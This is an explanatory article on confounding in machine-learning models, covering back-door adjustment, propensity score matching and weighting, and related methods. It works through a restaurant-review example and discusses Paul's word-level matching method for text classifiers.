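# Removing confounding from machine-learning models by matching, and the problem of hidden confounders

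## What goes wrong when a model learns from confounded data?

A confounder is a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, give the example of smoking and life expectancy. A person's occupation may affect both how likely they are to smoke and how long they live, so a simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of occupation. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns the treatment by chance, regardless of occupation.

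Machine-learning models mostly learn from non-randomised data, such as product reviews, medical records and forum posts. Training reinforces any association that lowers the model's error, including those produced by a confounder. Researchers call an association between a feature and a label spurious when it does not come from an effect of the feature. One long-standing remedy is matching, which pairs each example that has the feature with one that lacks it but is alike in the recorded confounders, then compares labels within the pairs. Matching deals with recorded confounders, but much of the trouble comes from unrecorded ones.

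### One word in a thousand restaurant reviews

*Feature Selection as Causal Inference* (Paul, 2017) describes a set of restaurant reviews in which fast-food places have much lower scores than other restaurants. The word "drive-thru" is neutral, but it is correlated with negative sentiment because it appears mainly in reviews of fast food.

Suppose a site holds 1,000 restaurant reviews, half of them of fast food. A particular word appears in 80% of the fast-food reviews and 20% of the others. Among the fast-food reviews, 70% are negative, compared with 30% of the others. The word has no effect, so within each kind of restaurant, reviews with it are negative as often as reviews without it.

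| | With "drive-thru" | of which negative | Without it | of which negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Other restaurants | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All reviews | 500 | 310 (62%) | 500 | 190 (38%) |

A model that receives only the word and the label learns from the bottom row, where 62% of reviews with "drive-thru" are negative, compared with 38% of reviews without it. This 24-point gap is entirely spurious and exists because four in five reviews with the word are about fast food, while only one in five of the rest are.

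### What it would mean for the word to have an effect

Paul applies the vocabulary of experiments to text by treating the document as the patient, the word as the treatment and the class label as the outcome. T is 1 if a review contains "drive-thru" and 0 if it does not, and Y is 1 if the label is negative. Each review has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the label it would have with the word, and Y(0), the label it would have without it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this notation to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension of it to non-experimental data. Only one of the two outcomes occurs for each review, which makes causal inference a problem of missing data.

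Since nobody can observe both outcomes for one review, the usual target is the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

In the example, this is the share of negative labels if every review contained the word, minus the share if none did. An average can hide effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, invent a family of 20 people in which 10 would die if everyone had a heart transplant and 10 would die if nobody did. The average effect is zero, yet the operation would kill six people and save six others. In the family's observed data, 7 of the 13 who had a transplant died and 3 of the 7 who did not, so the transplant looks harmful. This gap could arise if the sicker people got the transplants.

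It is a little odd to say that a word causes a label, since a reviewer usually forms an opinion first and then finds words for it. Paul answers this with a thought experiment in which a reader sees the bag of words that makes up a review, and then one more word is added. Adding "terrible" might change the reader's verdict from neutral to negative, while adding "drive-thru" would rarely change it. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, make no causal claim about words and use causal inference methods only to get predictions that hold up when conditions change. Both approaches can use the same formula.

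### The causal graph and the back-door formula

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each cause to what it affects. The graph for the reviews has arrows from restaurant type to the word and to the label. No arrow joins the word and the label, but they are still associated because a path runs from the word back to restaurant type and then to the label. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this approach, calls this a back-door path, meaning a path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment.

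Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives a test for which variables to adjust for. A set of variables is sufficient if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the treatment itself affects. Restaurant type passes. Call it C. The back-door adjustment formula then reads

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_c P(Y=1 \mid T=t,\, C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

where *do* marks an intervention: somebody sets T to t, whatever the restaurant. The formula takes the negative rate within each restaurant type and averages those rates by how common each type is among all reviews. With the word, that gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. Without the word the sum is identical, and the difference is zero, as it should be. The misleading 62% comes from the same two rates with the wrong weights, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, because fast food makes up 80% of the reviews that happen to contain the word.

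This analysis depends on the direction of the arrows, which the table does not show. Suppose the treatment were a drive-thru lane instead of a word, and building one tended to turn a restaurant into a fast-food place, which then earned worse reviews. The arrow would now run from the lane to the restaurant type. Every number in the table could stay the same, but the right answer would be 24 points, because the lane lowers ratings by changing the restaurant type. Adjusting for type would remove this real effect from the estimate. Pearl claims that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, because a variable lying between cause and effect is associated with both, just as a confounder is.

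So it is not safe to adjust for every available variable. Keith and colleagues warn about colliders, which are variables that two others both influence. In an example they borrow from Pearl, a college gives scholarships only to students with either unusual musical talent or high grades. The two traits are unrelated in the general population but strongly related among scholarship holders, because any holder without musical talent must have high grades.

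Confounding is therefore only one source of spurious association. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also lists selection bias, as in the scholarship case, and reverse causation. In the reviews, reverse causation would arise if the site's staff added an apology to every negative review. Words of apology would then predict the label because the label had produced them. Adjusting for restaurant type would not help with selection bias or reverse causation.

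### What the formula takes for granted

The formula turns a question about two potential outcomes, one of them always missing, into arithmetic on observed data. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, set out the argument in three steps:

$$E[Y(t)] = E_C\big[E[Y(t)\mid C]\big] = E_C\big[E[Y(t)\mid C, T=t]\big] = E_C\big[E[Y\mid C, T=t]\big]$$

The first step splits an average into averages by restaurant type. The second replaces the average over all reviews of a given type with the average over those that have treatment t. This requires unconfoundedness (also called "ignorability" or "no unmeasured confounding"), the assumption that treatment is as good as random among examples with the same recorded variables. In the reviews, this means that among restaurants of the same type, whether a reviewer wrote "drive-thru" is unrelated to how negative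 the review would have been with or without the word. The third step replaces the potential outcome with the observed one. This is valid if the treatment has only one version, so that the label we observe for a review with the word is the label Y(1) refers to.

The last expression also has to exist, and for that the data need overlap, which many authors call positivity:

$$0 < P(T=1 \mid C=c) < 1 \quad \text{for every } c$$

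The quantity in the middle, the probability of treatment given the recorded confounders, is the propensity score, which most matching relies on. Here it is 0.8 for fast food and 0.2 for other restaurants, so both kinds of restaurant have reviews with and without the word. If no reviews of other restaurants contained the word, the formula would require the negative rate for a group with no reviews, and any figure used there would be a guess.

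Researchers can check overlap by counting, but they can't test unconfoundedness because it concerns outcomes that never happened. Feder and colleagues therefore advise them to seek the judgement of domain experts. Hernán and Robins call these conditions "often heroic" for data from outside experiments. Wang and colleagues illustrate confounding with a job-training programme, where education and motivation may both lead people to enrol and help them find work regardless of the programme. The data probably include education, which would be a recorded confounder, C. They very likely omit motivation, which would make it a hidden confounder, U, and an analyst can't sum over the values of U without a column for it. Removing the restaurant type from the review data likewise brings back the 24 points, and nothing in the remaining columns shows that they are spurious.

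### When a predictor suffers

A spurious association can be useful when the only goal is prediction. On the example data, a classifier that labels a review negative if it contains "drive-thru" and positive otherwise is right 62% of the time. A classifier that applied the back-door formula to the word alone would give every review a 50% chance of being negative, so it would be right only half the time. If next year's reviews come from the same mixture, the adjustment lowers accuracy by 12 points without any benefit.

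People sometimes use confounded associations deliberately. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a setting in which genetic sequencing is too expensive, so researchers train a model to predict the diagnosis from images. For this purpose, the image features don't need to cause the disease.

Confounding does harm when the link between the confounder and the label changes after training. Suppose the fast-food chains improve and the other restaurants slip, so that the negative rates swap to 30% for fast food and 70% elsewhere. The word-based classifier now gets 38% right, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy would also drop, to 50%, if "drive-thru" became equally common in both kinds of review. By Feder and colleagues' definition, a spurious correlation requires a factor that is informative about both the features and the label in the training data, and whose relation to the label need not hold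 elsewhere. Their example is a diagnostic classifier trained on records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff format notes, so formatting predicts the diagnosis in training but is useless at a new site.

In one of Landeiro and Culotta's tasks, a classifier had to predict from a person's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The researchers sampled the data so that the relation between gender and city differed between the training and test sets, without altering any labels. Across their datasets, accuracy could fall steeply as the mismatch grew, in one case from 85% to 60%. They then fitted a classifier that received the confounder during training and averaged over it at prediction time, following the back-door formula. On the Twitter task, the strongly adjusted version beat ordinary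 logistic regression by about 20 points under extreme mismatch, and trailed its competitors by at most about 2 points when training and test data agreed. The method adjusts only for a confounder that the researchers have recorded and included.

The researchers also tested a shift that occurred naturally, using the task of predicting Canadian parliamentarians' parties from their floor speeches. Being in government is a confounder here because members of a governing party talk differently from the opposition. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so the confounder's relation to the label reversed between the training data and the test data. Ordinary logistic regression was among the slowest methods to recover as the researchers added examples from the 39th Parliament.

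More data of the same kind does not help. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a third variable that affects both the label and one of two input features, then flips the sign of its effect on that feature. After the flip, an ordinary predictor's error grew about 18-fold regardless of training set size, while a back-door-adjusted predictor's error stayed steady. The 18-fold figure depends on the simulation's coefficients, but the failure of more data to help is general, because extra examples from the old environment only make the estimate of the same spurious slope more precise.

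### When somebody acts on the feature

Even a stable association can mislead someone who wants to know what a feature does. Hernán and Robins imagine that aspirin halves the risk of death, but that doctors prescribe it mostly to people at high cardiovascular risk, so patients on aspirin die 1.5 times as often as the rest. A model that predicts higher mortality for patients prescribed aspirin would predict well, and might continue to do so for decades. But a doctor who withheld aspirin because of this association would kill patients. Likewise, a restaurant owner who sees that a model gives "drive-thru" a large negative weight and removes the word from the website will not improve the restaurant's reviews.

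A word's effect on the true label is different from its effect on a trained model's output. In the example, "drive-thru" has no effect on the true label, but its effect on the output may be large, because deleting it from a review can flip the classifier's prediction without changing what the reviewer thought. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for effects on the output. It uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may entail, contradict or be neutral towards the other. The odds ratio between "never" and the contradiction label in MNLI is 2.86, so the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. (For "drive-thru" and a negative label, the odds ratio is about 2.7.) The ratio for "never" describes the dataset, and a model trained on it may or may not use the word.

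Researchers tested whether text classifiers rely on surface patterns by having a language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, then measuring how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT, a widely used pretrained text model, depended on 9 of the 10 patterns they examined, and its successor RoBERTa depended on 6. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns tied to contradiction that BERT exploited, although both had trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no exploited patterns. A correlation in the training data is thus weak evidence about what a particular model has learned, and editing the input is a much better test. However, the test shows only what the model relies on, and the confounder still makes it hard to tell whether the pattern bears on the true label.

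### Confounding is not the same thing as unfairness

People also use "bias" to mean the unfair treatment of groups, but confounding can cause errors without treating any group unfairly, as when a classifier misreads "drive-thru". Landeiro and Culotta say explicitly that they are not trying to make predictions uniform across population groups. They expect health, for instance, to vary with demographics, and want a classifier that reflects this without mistaking a group's vocabulary for a symptom.

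Correcting for a spurious association can also help on a fairness measure. CivilComments is a collection of online comments with toxicity labels and annotations for eight demographic identities, and researchers often judge a classifier on it by its accuracy for the group on which it is least accurate. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced their training data on surface patterns that a program found, and matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of a method that relies on human-made group labels.

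Removing confounding can also leave unfairness in place. Suppose loan officers turned applicants down because of their race. Race then has a real effect on the recorded decisions, and that effect would remain even after a perfect adjustment for income, savings and every other factor the officers weighed.

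## How does matching remove a confounder that was recorded?

Matching is easy in the restaurant reviews because the only confounder, restaurant type, has two values. With several confounders, exact matches quickly become scarce. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) cites a 1947 study that began with 671 treated and 523 untreated people but found only 23 pairs who agreed on all six of its categorical variables. The propensity score avoids this shortage by replacing all the recorded confounders with a single number.

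### One number in place of many

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects*, introduced this score, e(C) = P(T=1 | C), and proved that among examples with the same score, the recorded confounders have the same distribution in the treated group as in the untreated group. The proof compares two probabilities. Suppose we know an example's confounders. They determine its score, so knowing the score as well adds nothing:

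$$P(T=1 \mid C,\, e(C)) = P(T=1 \mid C) = e(C)$$

Now suppose we know only the score. Examples that share it may have different confounders, but they all have the same probability of treatment, and the average of identical numbers is that number:

$$P(T=1 \mid e(C)) = E\big[P(T=1 \mid C) \mid e(C)\big] = E\big[e(C) \mid e(C)\big] = e(C)$$

The two probabilities are equal, so treatment is independent of the confounders once we know the score. So among examples with the same score, knowing whether one was treated gives us no further information about its confounders.

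Suppose a travel site has 300 hotel reviews and 100 café reviews, and "drive-thru" appears in 20% of each. Then 60 hotel reviews and 20 café reviews contain the word, while 240 and 80 do not. Hotels make up three-quarters of the reviews in both groups, those with the word and those without it, so an analyst can compare the groups without separating hotels from cafés. This balance holds only for the groups as a whole, and a single pair of reviews may well compare a hotel with a café.

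Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that if unconfoundedness holds given all the recorded confounders, it holds given the score alone:

$$P(T=1 \mid Y(0), Y(1), e(C)) = E\big[P(T=1 \mid Y(0), Y(1), C) \mid Y(0), Y(1), e(C)\big] = E\big[e(C) \mid Y(0), Y(1), e(C)\big] = e(C)$$

The second equality uses unconfoundedness to drop the potential outcomes from the inner probability. If overlap holds too, the difference in mean outcome between treated and untreated examples at any score equals the average effect at that score. Averaging over the scores in the whole population then gives the average treatment effect. The score is the coarsest function of the confounders that balances them, because it can be computed from any other function that does.

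### From raw data to matched pairs

Matching starts with choosing the variables to match on. Stuart recommends including every variable that may be related to both treatment and outcome, because omitting a confounder can cause a large bias, while including an irrelevant variable usually reduces precision only a little. Some studies match on 50 or even 100 variables. The main variables to exclude, as with the back-door formula, are those the treatment may have affected, such as the number of "helpful" votes a review received. Stuart also advises against using the outcomes in the matching, so that nobody can choose the matched sample that gives the answer they wanted.

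The next step is to obtain the score, which analysts usually have to estimate. Most use logistic regression, and some use boosted trees. The test of a score model is whether matching on the score balances the confounders, not how accurately the model predicts treatment. A model that predicted treatment perfectly would give every example a score of 0 or 1, so no treated example would have an untreated match. Stuart gives the example of adolescents among whom all the heavy drug users are also heavy drinkers. No method can separate the effects of the two habits in such data.

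For the matching itself, a common measure of distance is the difference between two examples' scores on the log-odds scale:

$$D_{ij} = \left|\log\frac{e_i}{1-e_i} - \log\frac{e_j}{1-e_j}\right|$$

Nearest-neighbour matching takes each treated example in turn and pairs it with the closest untreated one. Without replacement, each untreated example can be used only once. The running example has 500 reviews with the word and 500 without it, so every review is matched. But only 100 fast-food reviews lack the word and 400 contain it, so 300 of those with it must be matched to reviews of other kinds of restaurant. The matched data are the same as the original data, so the estimate is still 24 points.

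A caliper prevents this by ruling out any pair whose distance exceeds a set limit, often a quarter of the standard deviation of the log-odds. The log-odds are 1.39 for fast food and −1.39 for other restaurants, with a standard deviation of 1.39, so the limit is 0.35. A fast-food review and a review of another kind of restaurant are 2.77 apart, so the caliper excludes every such pair.

That leaves 100 pairs of fast-food reviews and 100 pairs of other reviews. If the chosen reviews are typical of their kind, 70 + 30 = 100 of the 200 reviews with the word are negative, and so are 100 of the 200 without it. The estimated effect is zero, which is correct. To get this estimate, the analyst had to discard 300 of the 500 reviews that contain the word, all of them about fast food, and another 300 that lack it.

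Discarding treated examples can also change which effect the analysis estimates. Suppose the word raised the chance of a negative label by 10 percentage points in fast-food reviews and had no effect elsewhere. Fast food accounts for 80% of the reviews containing the word, so the average effect among them, called the average treatment effect on the treated, would be 8 points. The matched sample is only half fast food, so it would give 5 points. Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, regard this change as reasonable if the analyst states it openly.

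Matching with replacement keeps every treated review. Each of the 100 fast-food reviews without the word is now matched about four times, so together they make up 80% of the comparison group, the same share as fast food in the treated group. Both groups have 310 negative labels out of 500, and the estimate is again zero. Stuart advises counting how often each untreated example is matched, because a handful may determine the whole estimate.

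### Checking the balance

The standard check is the standardised mean difference, computed for each confounder:

$$d = \frac{\bar{C}_{T=1} - \bar{C}_{T=0}}{s}$$

Here *s* is a standard deviation, which some analysts compute from the treated group and others pool from both groups. Fast food makes up 80% of the reviews with the word and 20% of those without it, and *s* is 0.4 either way, so *d* is 1.5 before matching. Matching with the caliper reduces *d* to zero, but matching without it leaves *d* at 1.5, so an analyst who checked *d* would know the matching had failed.

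Stuart gives 0.25 as the largest difference at which a later regression adjustment is trustworthy, while Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, uses a stricter rule of thumb, 0.1. The check should also cover squares and products of the confounders, since two groups can have the same averages and still differ in these. Significance tests are a poor substitute because throwing away data at random makes a difference less significant without making it smaller.

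If a confounder remains unbalanced, the analyst is supposed to add terms for it to the score model and match again. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, read 230 articles that had applied propensity score matching to real data and found that only 6% repeated the matching in response to balance checks.

The analyst looks at the outcomes only after this. The simplest estimate is the difference in mean outcome between the matched groups. Stuart recommends also running a regression on the matched data to remove small remaining differences, and reports that matching and regression work best together.

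### When more data does not help

A bigger dataset fixes the shortage of fast-food reviews without "drive-thru" only if it adds reviews of that kind. Suppose the site adds 1,000 reviews of other restaurants, none containing the word. There are now three times as many reviews without the word as with it, but fast food still has 400 with and 100 without. Matching without replacement and without a caliper still pairs 300 fast-food reviews that contain the word with reviews of other restaurants. Of those 300, 210 are negative, compared with 90 of their partners. Averaged over all 500 pairs, the difference of 120 is 24 percentage points, the same as before.

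Sävje (2021), in *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement*, proved that this problem is general. A consistent estimator is one that settles on the right answer as the sample grows. Matching without replacement is usually inconsistent for the effect on the treated if some examples have scores above one-half, because untreated examples run out there however large the sample is. Under mild conditions the estimate tends to

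$$\tau + \frac{P(e(C) \ge p^*)}{2\,P(T=1)}\Big(E[Y(0) \mid T=1,\, e(C) \ge p^*] - E[Y(0) \mid T=0,\, e(C) \ge p^*]\Big)$$

where τ is the true effect on the treated and p* is the lowest score at or above which at least half of all examples are treated. The bracket is the confounding that remains in that region. The bias disappears only if nobody has a score above one-half or if the examples in the region happen to be unconfounded.

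In one of Sävje's simulations, which matched on a score that predicts the outcome, the true effect was 1. The average error fell from 0.27 with 100 examples to 0.16 with a million, and more examples would not have reduced it further. The standard error fell to 0.003, so a confidence interval would have been very narrow and would have excluded the true effect.

Matching with replacement avoids the problem, and so does allowing each untreated example to be matched a limited number of times. If each can be matched twice, scores up to two-thirds are safe. The fast-food reviews, with a score of 0.8, require allowing four matches per untreated example. A caliper also works if it narrows as the sample grows and the analyst reweights the remaining pairs to make up for the treated examples it excludes. Sävje does not rule out matching without replacement, since some analysts may accept a small bias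 for a simpler analysis. The balance check would reveal a large bias.

### Weighting instead of discarding

Inverse-probability weighting keeps all 1,000 reviews. Each treated example gets the weight 1/e(C) and each untreated example gets 1/(1 − e(C)), so reviews that are rare for their kind of restaurant count for more.

| | Reviews | Weight | Weighted reviews | Weighted negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
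| Fast food, with the word | 400 | 1.25 | 500 | 350 |
| Other, with the word | 100 | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Fast food, without it | 100 | 5 | 500 | 350 |
| Other, without it | 400 | 1.25 | 500 | 150 |

Each group now has the same mix of reviews as the whole site, half fast food and half not. Half of the weighted reviews in each group are negative, so the estimated effect of the word is zero. This estimate is also more precise than the matched one, because the weighted reviews with the word give as much information as 320 equally weighted reviews, compared with 200 after matching with the caliper.

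To estimate the effect on the treated instead, the analyst leaves the treated reviews unweighted and gives each untreated review the weight e(C)/(1 − e(C)). This weight is 4 for fast-food reviews and 0.25 for the rest. The weighted negative rate among reviews without the word is then 62%, the same as among reviews with it.

Extreme weights can make the estimate unreliable. If 495 of the 500 fast-food reviews contained the word, the five that did not would each have a weight of 100, and one unusual label among them would shift the estimate noticeably. Analysts sometimes cap the weights, but Stuart found little guidance on where to set the cap. Errors in the estimated score also matter more than in matching, because weighting uses the score directly in the estimate.

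### Coarsened exact matching and entropy balancing

Both the matching and the weighting described so far depend on a score model that may fail to balance the confounders. Two other methods try to balance them directly.

Coarsened exact matching relaxes the requirement that matched reviews be identical. Suppose the site also records the average price of a meal. The analyst groups prices into bins, such as under $10, $10 to $25 and over $25, and sorts the reviews into cells by restaurant type and price bin. The analyst then drops any cell that lacks either treated or untreated reviews. The remaining reviews keep their original prices and get weights that adjust for the different cell sizes. King, in *Matching without Balance Checking*, calls the method simple and ancient.

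Matching within bins lets the analyst decide in advance how far apart two matched reviews can be on each variable. Iacus and colleagues show that tightening the bins for one variable leaves the limits on the others unchanged. With most other methods, improving the balance on price might worsen it on location. But the number of cells grows very quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with three bins each make 59,049 cells, so in a modest dataset most cells that contain any reviews will lack one of the two groups, and the analyst will discard nearly all of the reviews.

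Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, proposed a method that discards nothing. The analyst states which averages must agree between the groups, and an algorithm finds the weights for the untreated examples that achieve this while staying as close to equal as possible:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{q_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i\, c_r(C_i) = m_r \ \text{for each } r, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i \ge 0$$

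The q's are the starting weights, normally all equal. Each c_r is a function of the confounders, such as price or price squared, and m_r is its average in the treated group.

In the reviews, the only requirement is that 80% of the weight goes to fast food. Each of the 100 fast-food reviews without the word gets a weight of 0.008, and each of the 400 other reviews without it gets 0.0005. This ratio of 16 to 1 matches the propensity score's 4 to 0.25, and coarsened exact matching would give it too, because the only confounder has just two values.

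Balancing the average of a variable like price does not guarantee that individual reviews are comparable. Suppose every restaurant whose reviews contain a given word charges $20, while half of the others charge $10 and half charge $30. The average price is the same in both groups, but no review with the word can be matched to one without it at the same price. Hainmueller's method lets the analyst add requirements on the variance and higher moments, but it guarantees balance only on what the analyst lists. In this example, a requirement on the variance would have no solution, because the $10 and $30 restaurants cannot be weighted to have both an average of $20 and a variance of zero.

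### Double machine learning

When there are many confounders and the relationships between them are unknown, an analyst may want to use a flexible model such as a random forest or a neural network. But these models shrink their predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting, so they remove only part of the confounding. Double machine learning, which the econometrician Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues described in a 2018 paper, reduces this error by using two models.

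One model predicts the outcome from the confounders, and the other predicts the treatment, which makes it a propensity score model. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and regresses what remains of the outcome on what remains of the treatment:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i (T_i - \hat{e}(C_i))\,(Y_i - \hat{m}(C_i))}{\sum_i (T_i - \hat{e}(C_i))^2}$$

Here m̂ is the outcome model. To keep overfitting from biasing the estimate, the analyst fits the models on one part of the data, applies the formula to another part, and then swaps the parts.

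The review example shows why two models help. Suppose the outcome model predicts a 60% negative rate for fast food and 40% for other restaurants, when the true rates are 70% and 30%. An analyst who subtracted these predictions and compared treated and untreated reviews would still find a spurious effect of 12 points. If the treatment model is correct, the formula gives zero even though the outcome model is wrong. If the treatment model is also off by 0.1, predicting 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives 5.9 points.

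Halving both errors lowers the estimate from the outcome model alone to 6 points and the double estimate to 1.5, because the double estimate's error depends on the product of the two models' errors. Stuart describes a related property of doubly robust methods, which give accurate estimates if either the score model or the outcome model is correct.

The method still needs overlap. If the confounders predict the treatment almost perfectly, little is left after subtraction, and the estimate divides one tiny number by another. This simple version also assumes that the effect is the same for everybody. If it varies, the result is an average weighted most heavily toward examples with scores near one-half. A flexible model also makes it tempting to include every available column, even those that the treatment affected.

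### The dispute over pruning

King and Nielsen object to matching on the propensity score, but not to weighting by it. They distinguish two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, the groups may still differ by chance. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher first pairs people who are alike on every recorded variable and then randomises within each pair, so the groups match exactly on those variables. Matching on the score can at best imitate a completely randomised experiment, because it treats examples with the same score as interchangeable.

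In the example of hotels and cafés, every review on the travel site has a score of 0.2, so a hotel paired with a café counts as a perfect match. Random pairing produces such a mismatch in three pairs out of eight, and a tighter caliper cannot remove them. If the analyst keeps discarding pairs anyway, the choice of which to drop is random with respect to hotels and cafés, so the groups tend to become less alike as they shrink. The gap between their shares of hotels has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points with 80 random pairs and about 19 with 10.

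King and Nielsen simulated 100 treated and 100 untreated units with two confounders, then estimated the effect with 512 regression models at each stage of pruning. When they matched on the propensity score, the spread of the estimates fell at first and later rose sharply. They call this the propensity score matching paradox. The spread kept falling when they matched on the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the confounders themselves after allowing for their variances and correlations.

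They also reanalysed two published studies, one of civic education in Kenya and one of sudden cuts in foreign aid. In both, stricter calipers on the score made the imbalance worse from the start. They found similar patterns in almost all of the more than 20 unpublished datasets they examined.

Wan replied that this imbalance is due to chance and causes no bias. King and Nielsen measured imbalance by the distance between paired units, which can't be negative, so differences in opposite directions never cancel. Wan generated 5,000 samples of 1,500 people with five confounders and matched them with narrower and narrower calipers. The standardised difference on one confounder, which can be positive or negative, averaged about zero at the usual caliper of 0.2 standard deviations and at narrower ones. The Mahalanobis distance fell until the caliper reached 0.2 and then rose, as King and Nielsen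 had reported.

Wan also objects that they showed bias by reporting the largest of the 512 estimates, which would exaggerate the effect even in a randomised trial. In Wan's simulations, simple regression models gave the right answer on average when the caliper was reasonable, even if the models were misspecified.

In the Kenyan data, whether matching improved balance depended on the measure. King and Nielsen found that the first round of score matching left the pairwise imbalance worse than in the original data. In the guide to the MatchingFrontier software, which uses the same data, the largest standardised difference on any confounder fell from 0.36 to just under 0.10. But when the guide's code then dropped the most distant pairs, the gap between the groups' overall distributions widened.

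Wan is right that the extra imbalance is not confounding, since it would average out over many samples. But an analyst has only one sample. Wan's own simulations show that as the caliper shrinks past the usual width, a growing share of samples have a standardised difference above 0.1, and in each of those the estimate may be well off. Both sides' evidence therefore supports narrowing the caliper only until the groups are balanced, and choosing the outcome model in advance. If the confounders themselves can be matched well, matching on them directly is better still, because it also removes chance differences. But it does not solve the shortage of untreated examples. Sävje points out that the propensity score is the coarsest balancing score, so matching without replacement on anything finer makes the shortage worse.

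### Only recorded variables count

Every method here, from nearest-neighbour matching to double machine learning, adjusts only for variables recorded in the data. Suppose the site had recorded each review's day of the week instead of the type of restaurant, and that the day is unrelated to the word or the label. Every review then has a score of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The two groups have the same mix of days, so the standardised differences are all zero and the balance check passes. The estimated effect is 24 points. Double machine learning with two perfect models based on the day of the week also gives 24.

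Stuart is fairly optimistic about unrecorded variables, noting that matching on recorded variables also balances them to the extent that the two are correlated. In the reviews, matching on price would help balance restaurant type if fast food is nearly always cheap. Any part of restaurant type that price does not capture would still confound the comparison, and a sensitivity analysis can only show how strong that part would have to be to explain the result. When Rosenbaum and Rubin set up the theory in 1983, they noted that the recorded covariates may not include everything that determined who was treated.

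## How is matching applied to the features a model learns?

The restaurant site in the running example records each restaurant's type, but most collections of text have no such column. The other words in a text can be used in its place. For example, a review that mentions fries, a counter and a line of cars is probably about fast food. Paul used this idea in 2017 to build a matching method for word features. Other researchers have used matching to train neural networks and to study their activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an output.

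### Each word as a treatment

Paul's method takes the words of the vocabulary one at a time. For "drive-thru", a logistic regression learns to predict from all the other words in a review whether "drive-thru" appears too. Its prediction is the review's propensity score for that word:

$$e_w(d) = P(w \in d \mid d \setminus \{w\})$$

where d is the set of words in the review. Words typical of fast food raise the score, so reviews with similar scores should be about similar restaurants. Nobody has to name restaurant type as a confounder, but the other words have to reveal it.

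The program then pairs each review that contains the word with one that lacks it and has a similar score, using each review only once. For speed, it sorts the reviews into 100 bins by score and draws a partner at random from the nearest bin that has one. It drops any pair whose scores are too far apart. A significance test compares the labels within the remaining pairs, and the words with the smallest p-values become the features of a sentiment classifier.

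Paul tested this on 20,000 reviews of doctors, 50,000 of movies and 100,000 of products, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each corpus. The comparison method ranked words by an ordinary chi-squared test, which measures how strongly a word is associated with a label, without matching. For each ranking, Paul trained classifiers on a growing share of the words, starting from the top, and calculated the area under the curve of their F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. The table gives the matched ranking's lead over the chi-squared ranking.

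| Trained on | Tested on doctors | Tested on movies | Tested on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +.001 | +.014 | +.030 |
| Movies | +.101 | +.067 | +.174 |
| Products | −.005 | +.005 | −.004 |

Matching did better in seven of the nine comparisons, though in one of them not significantly. The mean gain was .021 when the training and test reviews came from the same corpus and .053 when they came from different ones. We would expect this difference if matching removes words that are useful only in the corpus they came from. But most of the gain comes from the classifiers trained on movie reviews. Without them, the mean gain on a different corpus is .011.

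Matching only partly corrected the ranking of the word "said", which has no obvious sentiment. Among the doctor reviews, the chi-squared test ranked it fifth before matching, and it was more strongly associated with negative reviews than "horrible" was. Patients tend to use "said" when they describe dealings with office staff, and those descriptions are mostly complaints. After matching, it fell to tenth out of 2,422 words, which is still very high for a neutral word.

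Loose matching may be part of the reason. Paul chose the largest allowed gap between scores based on how well the final classifier did on held-out reviews, rather than whether the matched groups were balanced. The recommended gap was two standard deviations, while the guidance Paul cites suggests 0.2 or 0.8. One published pair for the word "said" matches a review with a score of .63 to one with .50.

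### A slip in the printed test

For paired data like these, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose labels differ. Let b be the number of pairs in which the review with the word is negative and its partner is positive, and let c be the number in which the labels are the other way round. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The test ignores the a pairs in which both reviews are negative and the d pairs in which both are positive, because the label in these pairs is the same with or without the word.

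Paul names McNemar's test but prints the formula (TN − CP)²/(TN + CP). TN is the number of reviews with the word that are negative, and CP is the number of partners without it that are positive. This means that TN = a + b and CP = b + d, so

$$TN - CP = a - d$$

The pairs whose labels differ cancel out of the numerator, leaving only the pairs that McNemar's test excludes. In the four example pairs Paul prints for "said", both reviews are negative in two pairs, only the review with "said" is negative in one, and only its partner is negative in the other. McNemar's statistic is therefore 0, but the printed formula gives (3 − 1)²/(3 + 1) = 1.

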